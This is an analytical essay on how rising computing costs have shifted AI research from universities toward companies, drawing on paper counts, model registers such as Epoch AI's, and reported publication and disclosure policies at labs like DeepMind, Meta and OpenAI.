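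The rise in costs is much better established. Ahmed and Wahed cite an estimate that training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, cost $35 million. The annual budget of Carnegie Mellon's robotics lab, the largest in the world, was $90 million at the time. They also cite an OpenAI estimate that the compute used to train the best-known models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than elevenfold a year. Later estimates of the growth rate are lower. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) gives a doubling time of six months, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) gives roughly five months for notable models, or about fivefold a year. Even these rates far exceed the growth of university budgets. Allen and Taufer report that median research spending at American computing departments with doctoral programmes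 rose by about 50% between 2020 and 2025.

### The natural experiment of 2012

Ahmed and Wahed compared the years before and after 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify objects in photographs. Its makers had trained it on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips then used mainly for video games and animation, and its success surprised most of the field. If organisations did not see the change coming, they could not have prepared for it, which makes the comparison more like an experiment.

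Such a comparison would still mix deep learning with everything else that changed in computer science. Ahmed and Wahed therefore collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were in AI and 47 in other fields, such as mobile computing and software engineering. They used the 47 to predict what would have happened at the ten without deep learning. Their method, generalised synthetic control, fits this equation:

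Yᵢₜ = θᵢₜDᵢₜ + bXᵢₜ + λᵢfₜ + αᵢ + ηₜ + εᵢₜ

Y is the number of papers that a group of organisations has at conference i in year t, and X is the total number of papers there. α allows for lasting differences between conferences, η allows for events that affect all of them in a given year, and ε is random error. The f terms are hidden trends that the method finds in the 47 other conferences, and λ measures how closely a conference follows them. For the AI conferences, the method estimates λ from the years before 2012 and projects the trends forward. D is 1 for AI conferences from 2012 onwards and 0 otherwise, so θ is the gap between the actual number of papers and the projection.

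The table gives the average gap in papers per conference per year. The university groups follow the QS World University Rankings, and an asterisk marks estimates that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Group | Whole counting | Fractional counting |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | +46.6 | +26.0 |
| 46 large technology firms | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities 51–100 | +4.2* | −6.1 |
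| Universities 101–200 | −0.1* | −6.2 |
| Universities 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

By these estimates, about two thirds of the top-50 universities' extra papers had a company co-author. Joint papers by companies and these universities rose by 26 per conference, while papers by companies alone rose by only eight. Companies' joint papers with universities ranked 301 to 500 rose by only four.

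Universities ranked 51 to 200 showed no loss under whole counting but did under fractional counting, because they still appeared on papers but supplied a smaller share of each paper's authors. Losses also don't grow steadily down the ranking, as they should if money were decisive. Under whole counting, universities ranked 201 to 300 lost more than twice as many papers as those ranked 301 to 500.

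To check their method, Ahmed and Wahed pretended that the shock came in 2009, and separately that it had hit software engineering conferences. They found no effect in either case. They also got results similar to their main ones when they used the 2011 university ranking, which the events of 2012 could not have influenced.

A causal reading also requires that deep learning did not affect the other 47 conferences. Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge that it may have, because companies that moved into AI may have cut back elsewhere. If so, the projection for companies would be too low and their estimated gain too large.

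A bigger problem is that the comparison measures the effect of deep learning as a whole, not just computing costs. AlexNet's success also made AI research more valuable commercially, so companies hired professors and bought startups. They would probably have published more even if GPUs had been free. The checks can't separate these causes because they all began with the same event. Ahmed and Wahed try to isolate computing by relating paper counts to OpenAI's compute estimates. But those estimates have only one value per year for all conferences, so the relationship could reflect almost anything else that grew quickly after 2012.

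The lower-ranked universities that Ahmed and Wahed describe as crowded out lost share, but they may well have published more papers than before. AI conferences grew enormously, and the equation adjusts for conference size. For universities ranked 201 to 300, each extra paper at a conference is associated with 0.126 extra papers from the group. If a conference grew by 500 papers, the model would predict 63 more from these universities, and a shortfall of 14 would still leave them with 49 more than before.

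Computer vision, the field that AlexNet changed first, also saw companies' share of papers grow while more institutions published. Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos (2021), in *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision*, examined 14,686 papers from five conferences. Between 2010 and 2019, the share with at least one company author rose from under 20% to over 40%, and the number of universities and companies publishing each year rose from 439 to 767.

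In 2019, the last year of Ahmed and Wahed's data, the estimated effect on large technology firms was still rising and had reached about 180 papers per conference. Companies' involvement in papers seems to have levelled off soon afterwards, although the trend up to 2019 suggested that they would dominate the conferences within a few years.

### Company papers and company models

Ahmed and Wahed returned to the subject in the journal *Science* in 2023, with Neil Thompson of MIT. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* gives their main figures:

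| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at ten leading conferences with a company author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Standard tests on which a company, alone or with a university, had the best model | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

They also found that companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than universities' in 2021. Eastwood's *Study* quotes Thompson as concluding that academics were indeed getting "priced out".

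The figures support the claim that computing costs push universities out much better for models than for papers. Companies went from building few of the largest models to building nearly all of them, while their presence on papers grew by 16 percentage points in twenty years. The two measures of models also sharpen this contrast. A list of the largest models covers the work where cost matters most, and a count of winners leaves out a university that comes a close second. Comparing models by size is also only a rough guide to the computing used, because it ignores the amount of training data.

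The gap between companies' share of notable models and their presence on papers is wider in later data. According to Allen and Taufer, companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and Epoch AI identified none from universities. Companies' presence on papers barely changed between 2021 and 2025 in the corrected arXiv figures, though arXiv is less selective than the ten conferences.

### Subjects that need more computing

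If cost drives universities out, it should do so most in the subfields that need the most computing. Besiroglu and colleagues tested this on about 1.2 million papers from 2012 to 2021 in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. They counted words that suggest heavy computing, such as "GPU", "billion" and "large-scale", in the papers' abstracts and compared the counts with the share of papers that had only academic authors.

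A 10% rise in the use of these words was associated with a 1.73% fall in the academic-only share. The fall was 2.43% in natural language processing and 2.76% in language modelling. These changes are modest. If the 1.73% is a relative change, an academic-only share of 60% would fall to about 59%.

This is a correlation, and the cause could run the other way. Suppose that 10% of academic-only abstracts and 30% of all others mention computing. If companies join a subfield for commercial reasons and the academic-only share drops from 80% to 70%, the proportion of abstracts that mention computing rises from 14% to 16%, even though nobody has changed how they do research and no university has run short of money. A third factor, such as the commercial promise of machine translation, could also attract both companies and large experiments.

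The word list may strengthen the correlation too. Besiroglu and colleagues chose the words from abstracts of papers on models that took at least 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and the list includes "GPT", "Megatron" and "Gshard", all names from company projects. A subfield with many company papers will score highly on such words almost by definition. Besiroglu and colleagues report that other reasonable lists give the same general picture, which partly answers this objection but does not establish the direction of causation.

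The share of papers with only academic authors can also fall because academics are writing with companies more often. A paper that a professor writes with a co-author at Google isn't counted as academic-only, even though the professor is still working in the field.

### Universities in foundation-model research

Foundation models, large models that people adapt to many tasks, should be the hardest area for universities. Besiroglu and colleagues found that of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, 16 came from companies alone and one from universities alone. The researchers expected universities to be sidelined from research on such models.

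By contrast, universities led about three quarters of the foundation model papers studied in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025). Hao, Huang and colleagues found 5,889 papers on the subject among 34,828 accepted at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024, then added about 600 rejected or withdrawn papers from ICLR, for a total of 6,517. They credited each paper to the senior author's first institution, which gave 4,851 papers to 611 academic institutions and 1,425 to 163 companies. These totals seem to include the rejected papers. This method leaves out companies' contributions to joint papers whose senior author is a professor.

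Hao and colleagues note that universities and companies published similar numbers of papers on average, at 7.93 and 8.72 per institution. But output is much more unequal among companies, with a standard deviation of 29.05 papers against 16.62 for universities. The HHI calculated from these figures is the same as if about 113 universities, rather than 611, had published equal numbers of papers, and about 13 companies rather than 163.

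Computing was less closely linked to success than the compute divide might suggest. The number of GPUs an institution had was not consistently related to how many papers it produced and was only modestly related to citations. Total computing speed, which also reflects GPU quality, was more clearly related to both, particularly to the number of papers from companies. Rejected ICLR papers used somewhat less computing on average than accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar.

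These results rest on limited data, since only about 17% of the papers gave a GPU count. Hao and colleagues therefore also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers, recruiting them through university mailing lists and social media and offering a $20 gift card. The survey has no response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. Among the 140 papers with both a published and a self-reported GPU count, the self-reported count was higher for 46% and lower for 15%. Some authors explained that the extra GPUs ran experiments they left out of the paper. Published figures therefore tend to understate how much computing research takes.

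In a larger study of language research, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 13,921 papers from three conferences between 2020 and 2025. They measured each paper's computing capability by multiplying the number of GPUs by their peak speed. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the top 20% of papers by this measure had 84% to 90% of all reported computing capability, but only 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the awards.

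Chen and colleagues then compared papers from the same year and conference, on the same topic, with similar numbers of authors and institutions. Ten times more computing capability was associated with a citation rank 3.5 percentile points higher. Accounting for capability explained only another 0.4% of the variation in citation rank. When they ranked citations differently, the link was smaller and might have been due to chance.

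This is good evidence that a paper can do well without much hardware, but it is limited evidence about who is excluded. The study includes only papers accepted at a leading conference, so it misses any idea a student drops because the experiment would need 500 GPUs. Only 38.5% of the papers gave enough detail to calculate their computing capability, and a paper that uses a company's model through an API may report no hardware at all.

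Among papers that reported their hardware, its median computing power also rose nearly fourteenfold between 2020 and 2025, mostly because researchers bought newer GPUs and used three to eight of them instead of one or two. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more. Papers with company authors used more powerful hardware, even after Chen and colleagues adjusted for topic.

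### What university researchers can run

Surveys come closer to measuring exclusion because they can cover experiments that researchers never ran. For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. Most said they would run more compute-intensive experiments if they had the hardware. The sample is small and was recruited through social media and word of mouth, so dissatisfied academics may be overrepresented. However, the four-GPU figure matches the median for papers in Hao and colleagues' collection.

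Khandelwal and colleagues argue that part of the barrier for universities is that many academics underestimate what four GPUs can do. They measured how long it would take to train existing models from scratch on university hardware. Training Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took three days on 64 GPUs. With efficient software, four A100 GPUs (a common data-centre type) could do this in 18 days, using less than half as many GPU-days. A machine with four A100s cost about $85,000.

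But training larger models on the same four GPUs soon becomes impractical. A version of Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters would take 170 days. Llama 2-70B, which took 1.72 million chip-hours to train, would take about 49 years even if it fitted in the GPUs' memory. None of the software methods that Khandelwal and colleagues tested saves nearly enough time to make up the difference.

Researchers can sometimes borrow larger machines. According to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report from a US National Science Foundation (NSF) workshop, shared campus clusters typically have a few hundred data-centre GPUs, and researchers often face long delays. Internships and joint projects at companies such as Google and Meta give some academics access to clusters of hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. This access helps explain why joint papers have remained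 common. It also favours universities that already have company connections, as the top 50 did in Ahmed and Wahed's data.

Access to computing also differs greatly among universities. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of the users of the country's shared academic computing resources between 2014 and 2023, and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. Research spending is also becoming more unequal. In the latest year of data, it grew by about 60%, to $45.5 million, at the 90th percentile of computing departments, but barely changed at the 10th and 25th percentiles. The gap between rich and poor universities may therefore be widening even while universities as a whole keep their share of papers.

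### Cheaper questions and other people's models

One response to these figures is that academics have adapted. They can study questions that need little computing, or start from a model that a company has already trained. One early example is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. In Hao and colleagues' collection, Meta's open-weight LLaMA models were the most widely used.

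Whether this is continued participation or displacement depends partly on whether academics would have chosen the cheaper work anyway, and some would have. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that a small improvement in a well-explored area may be worth a great deal to a company but offer little scientific novelty. Much of the work on released models, such as studying how they behave, where they fail and how to adapt them, is also central to machine learning, regardless of who trained them.

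Universities may have kept working on the same problems as companies, while those with less money used cheaper methods. Kotseruba and colleagues sorted computer vision papers into 20 topics and found that companies and universities worked on similar ones. Ahmed and Wahed compared the vocabulary of abstracts at AAAI, a general AI conference, between 2012 and 2018. Large firms used more terms from deep learning, while lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods, such as support vector machines, and about the cost of computation. These findings are compatible because a topic such as face recognition can include both cheap and expensive methods.

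Displacement is clearest in pre-training, the initial training of a model from scratch. Only 13.3% of the papers in Hao and colleagues' collection focused on it, compared with 48.7% on using finished models and 36.1% on adapting them. Even if universities had written all the pre-training papers, these would be only about 18% of their output on foundation models. Pre-training was also the only stage that used significantly more GPUs. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 17% of academics had pre-trained models, all with under a billion parameters. Most respondents wanted to run more expensive experiments, so preference alone is a poor explanation for the low figure, though people often ask for more of something when a survey doesn't mention the price.

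Leaving pre-training to companies can slow the correction of mistakes. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that links images with text. Researchers first credited its success to its training objective, the rule that defines what the model should learn. Controlled experiments showed only years later that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Such experiments involve training several versions of a model that differ in one respect, so they can cost more than training a single model. A university that can only adapt released weights cannot run them.

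Adapting also makes universities dependent on the companies that release models. If a company changes or withdraws a model, researchers who use it through an API may be unable to repeat their experiments. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that the divide increasingly depends on access to models, budgets and information from the platforms, as well as on who owns GPUs.

Universities have therefore kept their place in machine learning research but have largely lost the ability to train large models. Public money can partly offset this loss. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Chinese research organisations, some with generous government support, trained a notable fraction of the large models developed outside industry. A respondent in Khandelwal and colleagues' study described a Swiss programme with 10,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs for the country's universities.

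The United States has spread its support more thinly. A pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. At the 2024 price of about $30,000 per H100 GPU, the whole award would buy fewer than 1,200.

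## What companies leave unpublished or unreleased

University researchers who can't train large models depend on companies to release theirs and explain how they built them. If companies stop, outsiders lose that knowledge, and paper counts become misleading because they omit the unpublished work.

Suppose a field consists of two companies and eight universities. At first each company produces 300 findings a year and each university 50, and all ten publish a paper on every finding. Later each company produces 450 findings a year but publishes only 50, while the universities' numbers do not change.

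| Measure | At first | Later, by published papers | Later, by all findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 1,300 |
| Share of the two companies | 60% | 20% | 69% |
| HHI | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Effective number of actors | 5 | 10 | 4 |

Research has become more concentrated, but an analyst who saw only the papers would report that it had spread out, because the effective number of actors publishing has doubled to ten. The only sign of concentration in the papers is that their number has halved, and even that would disappear if ten new universities joined the field and published 50 papers each.

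The real counts show nothing so drastic. The corrected share of industry-only papers on arXiv was 9% in both 2021 and 2025, although companies' own papers have become rarer among the most-cited papers. But a company chooses which papers to hold back, so it can withhold much of its most valuable work without publishing noticeably fewer papers. Evidence of this has to come from the companies' records, policies and staff.

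### Startups with few papers

In *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a preprint from July 2026, Stanford professor of medicine John Ioannidis and his co-authors counted the papers led by company authors at 317 AI unicorns, which are privately owned startups worth at least a billion dollars. They found 2,077 such papers, but more than half of the companies had none. In 2025, unicorns led only about one in every 1,000 AI papers.

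Citations were even more unequal. The top 5% of the companies, about 16, received over 90% of all citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. OpenAI's share alone adds about 0.16 to the HHI, so the effective number of companies, measured by citations, can't be much more than six.

The figure of one in 1,000 is compatible with Stanford HAI's estimate that companies produced 11.5% of AI papers in 2024, because the startup study leaves out Google, Microsoft and other large firms that publish heavily. It also counts only papers that the startups led, and universities lead most joint work. The low figure therefore doesn't imply that industry as a whole has stopped publishing.

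It is also unclear how much research the startups are withholding. A company that sells an app built on someone else's model may have few findings to publish. Ioannidis had earlier studied health-care unicorns, and MedCity News reported that only 34 of their 425 papers were highly cited. He said at the time that there could be legitimate reasons for companies' scientific output to lag behind their valuations.

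A more serious objection is that the AI study didn't count blog posts, technical reports, code or model weights, although many AI companies present their work in these forms. Anthropic, one of the leading developers of language models, ranks only seventh by citations, below the Japanese company Preferred Networks and the Chinese driverless-car company Momenta, which suggests that the measure misses a lot.

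Releasing code and weights can also do more to spread an ability than publishing a paper. In 2024 DeepMind released code for running AlphaFold3, its model for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules, and let academics use the weights. Independent groups have since built their own versions, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (2026). One scientist interviewed for the article therefore expected little harm to the field when DeepMind disbanded the original team.

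Blog posts and technical reports are weaker substitutes for papers because the company decides what to include, and no outside reviewer can insist on a missing detail. Counting them would show that startups communicate more than the study suggests, but not necessarily that other labs could repeat the work. The study is strong evidence that most AI startups contribute little to the scientific literature, but much weaker evidence of how much they know that others don't.

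### Publication policies at the largest labs

When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it said that it would encourage its researchers to publish their code and would share any patents with the world. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes how the company became less open. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in stages, starting with a smaller, less capable version. From GPT-3 onwards, it and much of the industry kept weights closed and training procedures secret. However, OpenAI later released a set of open-weight models called gpt-oss.

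Google DeepMind's restrictions extended to papers. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the lab had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to Slashdot's summary of the report, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher said they could not imagine the lab now releasing the Transformer paper, which introduced the design OpenAI used for its GPT models.

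ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind did not let researchers publish some papers at all. These accounts all rely on the same newspaper report, whose sources are mostly anonymous, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the report's claims.

An embargo and a ban affect paper counts differently. Suppose that in January, a lab that finishes 100 papers a year begins holding each one for six months. It will publish 50 papers that year, from July onwards, and 100 in every later year. Its output will seem to fall and then recover, although its researchers have worked at the same pace. A ban on a tenth of its papers would lower the count to 90 a year indefinitely, but that change could easily go unnoticed. The embargo may still matter more to other labs, because six months is a long time in a field where new models appear every few weeks.

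Google has remained one of the largest publishers in the field. Hao and colleagues found that Google and Microsoft were the two institutions that published the most papers on foundation models between 2022 and 2024, ahead of Tsinghua University, Meta and Stanford. Most of that period came before the reported embargo, but Google still had the third-highest number of authorships at NeurIPS in 2025.

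Companies may have changed which papers they publish more than how many. DeepMind held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. If this is correct, the published papers make both companies' models look better than they are.

Much of what outsiders know about such decisions comes from current and former employees, some of whom say they aren't free to speak. In November 2026, Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* reported growing frustration among DeepMind's London staff over contract clauses that place lifelong limits on criticizing the company. Google replied that it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts for new hires, according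 to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The employees want it to change the old contracts too.

Meta made a similar change in 2025 at FAIR, its research lab for fundamental AI. FAIR was known for its openness and developed the widely used deep learning software PyTorch. The Information reported that its researchers now had to pass an additional review before publishing. Meta wanted them to contribute more to its products and spend less time sharing research, which can help competitors. Yann LeCun, who co-founded the lab, told colleagues he was thinking of resigning as its chief scientist.

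According to heise online's *FAIR*, a Meta spokesperson replied that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". Both accounts could be true, because an extra review can delay papers or discourage people from writing them even if the reviewers never reject one.

Meta's policy on weights changed direction twice in 2026. In April it kept its new model, Muse Spark, proprietary, after years of releasing the weights of its Llama models. It said it hoped to open future versions, according to Quartz (2026). In August it released an open-weight model and promised more. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for lower American barriers to open models so that they could compete better with Chinese ones. In October Meta released the weights of a Muse model, which it announced in *Introducing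 Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 1.6 terabytes, so a lab would need 21 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold them. Meta says the model can run on Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers, presumably with the weights compressed by quantisation. The release is useful to a typical academic with four GPUs mainly in such a compressed form.

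Chinese labs, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, have also released the weights of many of their models. Outsiders can't tell from these releases how freely the labs' researchers can publish. A lab could release every model it finishes and still keep most of its research private, because people can use the weights to study the finished model but not to learn how the lab chose its training data or which experiments failed.

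### What developers disclose about their models

Of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI listed for 2025, developers offered 45 through an API, according to Stanford HAI. This was the most common form of access, followed by unrestricted open weights. API-only releases have increased steadily since 2020.

Training code, the software used to train a model, has become much harder to get. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as had unreleased code, so developers can't have withheld it for much more than half of the total. In 2025, they withheld it for 80 of the 95 models (84%) and made it open source for only four.

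Companies that don't sell API access also withhold code. Even if none of the 45 API models had published code, at least 35 of the other 50 also lacked it. Some of these were available only through a website or app, or not at all, but others probably had open weights. An outside lab can adapt an open-weight model, but without the code it can't repeat the training or check exactly what the developer did.

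Part of the decline in openness may reflect a change in who builds notable models. Academics often have more reason than companies to release code, because other researchers can then build on their work and cite it. As universities disappeared from the list, the average model would have become less open even if every remaining developer had kept the same policy. But some developers also changed their policies, as OpenAI's history shows.

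Companies have also stopped publishing basic facts about their largest models. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, amount of training data or training time for several of these models. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, more likely because the developers of the largest models stopped reporting them than because models stopped growing.

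Outsiders can still estimate training compute, which has continued to rise, but they can't use it to work out unpublished details such as a model's parameter count or the size of its training data. Training compute in FLOP is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could have a trillion parameters and about 17 trillion tokens of data, or half as many parameters and twice as much data. Another lab trying to match the model would want to know which combination it used. The estimates are also less certain. Stanford HAI finds that American models use more compute than Chinese ones, but warns that recent comparisons can't be fully confirmed because American developers haven't reported their figures.

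### Models kept inside the company

Developers sometimes use a model for months before releasing it. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before it released GPT-4 in 2023. A company that matched GPT-4 a year after its release would have been a year behind the best released models but 18 months behind the best models overall, released or not. Published estimates of the lag between companies use release dates, so they can leave out the time before release.

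Model registers also omit undisclosed models. Stanford HAI's figures, which draw on Epoch AI's data, have a category for unreleased models, but Epoch AI can list only models it knows about. The category therefore covers those that companies have described or that have become known in some other way.

An unreleased model is not necessarily ahead of its released rivals. Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised it for June, but missed that date and another in July, and still had not released the model in August. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a Google spokesperson who said the model was in testing. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the company's failure to prioritize coding ability.

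Google's strongest released model at that point ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on an index of overall performance. The delay seems to have been a sign that Google was behind. Assuming that every unreleased model is ahead of its competitors would therefore exaggerate how concentrated the most advanced work is.

Models that can do AI research are a special case, because a company might gain more from using one than from selling it. In interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear answer on what companies would do with such models. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected a public release, and six gave more mixed answers, including three who thought it would depend on the company.

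Those who expected secrecy thought that an internal model could speed up its developer's research and widen the gap between companies, since the leader would have a better research tool than its followers could buy. Other interviewees saw strong pressures towards release, because companies need revenue, employees leak news of breakthroughs, and people in the industry like to boast about what their models can do. Twenty opinions are a weak basis for a forecast, but they show that researchers take both possibilities seriously.

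Companies could also sell a weaker version of a model and keep the full one for themselves. This would be especially hard to detect, because a register would list the weaker version as available through an API, and tests would show only how far other companies were behind that version.

### Companies' reasons and their critics

Companies have a commercial reason to keep research secret, because it is expensive and rivals can use published methods for free. Google's Transformer paper, for example, helped OpenAI build the products that later threatened Google's search business. The Next Web (2026) gives a similar explanation for Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed. Open models attract outside developers, but they also reveal design improvements to rivals trying to catch up.

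Competition can also encourage companies to release models openly. Llama became the basis of thousands of applications and research projects, which made Meta's technology influential far beyond its own products. A company that is behind has less to lose by releasing its weights and may gain users from the leaders. That would help explain why Meta has changed its policy so often, and it suggests that a company that releases open models now may not keep doing so.

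Some defend secrecy on safety grounds, because a developer can't take back a model's weights once they are public. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its former chief scientist, predicted that within a few years everyone would agree that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Critics reply that companies became secretive just as their models became commercially useful.

The timing doesn't show whether companies withhold work for safety or commercial reasons, because a more capable model is both more dangerous and more valuable. What they withhold is better evidence. Safety could be a reason to keep back a powerful model's weights, or instructions for building one, but it doesn't explain why DeepMind would suppress a paper that only showed Gemini performing worse than a competitor. If the reports are accurate, at least some of the secrecy is commercial.

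Companies may also keep their defences secret because describing them could help attackers. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that this secrecy distorts the research record. It gives the example of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. One group of researchers did not know of any industry defences against several forms of this attack. Such defences may exist, but companies have little reason to publish them, while academics can readily publish a successful attack. The literature could therefore contain many attacks and few defences even if companies protect their models well. This imbalance would also make universities look more dominant in security research than they are.

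Outside critics worry most about whether anyone can check the companies' claims. Stanford HAI warns that withholding training code makes it harder for outside researchers to reproduce results and test developers' safety claims. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises similar concerns about scientific work that relies on proprietary models. It notes that researchers at poorer universities, especially in the Global South, often have to use older models or restricted free versions. They may therefore study weaknesses that the newest models no longer have, and miss new ones.

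When a company withholds a model for safety reasons, outsiders can learn little about it if the company discloses nothing, yet the more dangerous the company says the model is, the more reason they have to want their own assessment. There are options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A company can release a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or limit the weights to academics, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold3. It can also let independent researchers examine a model on the company's computers, so that they can look for mistakes without exposing the weights to rivals and attackers.

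## What registers of model releases show

Records of model releases cover work that paper counts miss, because a company that stops publishing papers usually still has to announce a model before selling it. The most widely used register belongs to Epoch AI, which was tracking over 3,700 models by November 2026, according to Our World in Data. Most published statistics use only the models that Epoch AI calls notable, so the results depend heavily on how it chooses those models.

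### How Epoch AI chooses notable models

Epoch AI adds a model to its register if reliable documents describe it and somebody has actually trained it. It marks the model as notable if at least one of these applies:

- Other papers have cited it more than 5,000 times.
- Training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.
- It has more than a million users a month.
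- It was the best model of its time at a task of genuine interest, usually according to a recognised benchmark (a standard test).
- It has similar historical significance.
- Epoch AI's staff judge it to be as notable as models that qualify in other ways.

A company's model qualifies on the day of its release if the company spent enough on training it. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $191 million to train, which alone puts the cost requirement at $1.9 million. The four-GPU machine that a typical academic can use costs a small fraction of that, and few universities have a product with a million users.

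University models therefore qualify as notable mainly through benchmark results and citations. By 2022, companies had the best model on most standard tests. Epoch AI found no notable models from universities alone in 2024, but Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) warned that this didn't mean universities had produced none. Because citations take years to accumulate, the academic count is always least complete for the latest year.

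The criteria have also changed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), a forecast based on the register, gave the citation requirement as 1,000 in April 2025; it is now 5,000. The number of notable models from 2018 fell from 51 in Stanford HAI's 2025 report to 37 in its 2026 report. Stricter criteria are a likely reason, and a higher citation requirement would remove academic models in particular.

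Epoch AI can miss models that meet the criteria. Its staff look for models by following the news, benchmarks and announcements from leading labs, and by running an automated web search every week. They try to add the most prominent models within days, but others can take months. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and probably worse for specialised fields such as audio.

These rules exclude many fairly large models. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* counted at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10²³ FLOP to train, of which only 156 were notable. The notable models are a poor guide to how many organisations can train a large model, though they show reasonably well who builds the best-known systems.

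### Notable models in 2025

Stanford HAI publishes yearly totals from the register. The table compares Stanford HAI's first count for 2024, from March 2025, with its first count for 2025, from February 2026.

| Notable models | 2024, first count | 2025, first count |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61 | 95 |
| Companies alone | 55 | 87 |
| Universities alone | 0 | 1 |
| Companies and universities together | 5 | 5 |
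| Other | 1 | 2 |
| United States | 40 | 50 |
| China | 15 | 30 |
| South Korea | 1 | 5 |

Companies alone built 92% of the notable models of 2025, up from 60% in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025). The actual shift away from universities was probably smaller, because their 2023 models had had longer to gather citations. But one or two late discoveries would hardly change the 2025 result, because Epoch AI would have to find another 79 notable models from outside the company category to bring the company share down to half.

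The table's 2024 figures are first counts that missed many models, which is why China's output appears to double in a year. Epoch AI kept adding models from 2024, and by February 2026 its total for that year had risen from 61 to 98. Stanford HAI's 2026 report, which uses the revised figures, finds that every major region released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. China's revised total for 2024 must therefore be above 30, more than twice the first count.

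China leads in a wider selection from the same register. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains and industrial policy, counts 164 models from 2025 that it describes as frontier models, 79 from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones. This sample is much larger than the notable list, so its definition of the frontier must be fairly loose. Chinese labs may release more large models but fewer notable ones, or Epoch AI may be slower to recognise their notable models. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the register may overlook countries that get less press coverage.

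*Artificial Intelligence* calculates an HHI for model releases across countries of 0.30 in 2023 and 0.55 in 2026, though the 2026 data are incomplete. It describes this as consolidation in the United States and China, but an even split between two countries would give only 0.50. The index cannot exceed the largest share, so one country must have released at least 55% of the 2026 models. The leading country seems to have pulled ahead since 2025, when the two were nearly level.

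### Concentration among organisations

OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Anthropic came next with seven, followed by xAI with five. Stanford HAI gives totals for 20 organisations, both for 2025 and for 2014 to 2025 as a whole, from which it is possible to calculate an HHI:

| Twenty listed organisations | 2025 | 2014 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models credited to them | 90 | 661 |
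| Largest total | OpenAI, 19 | Google, 191 |
| Universities' share of the credits | 10% | 26% |
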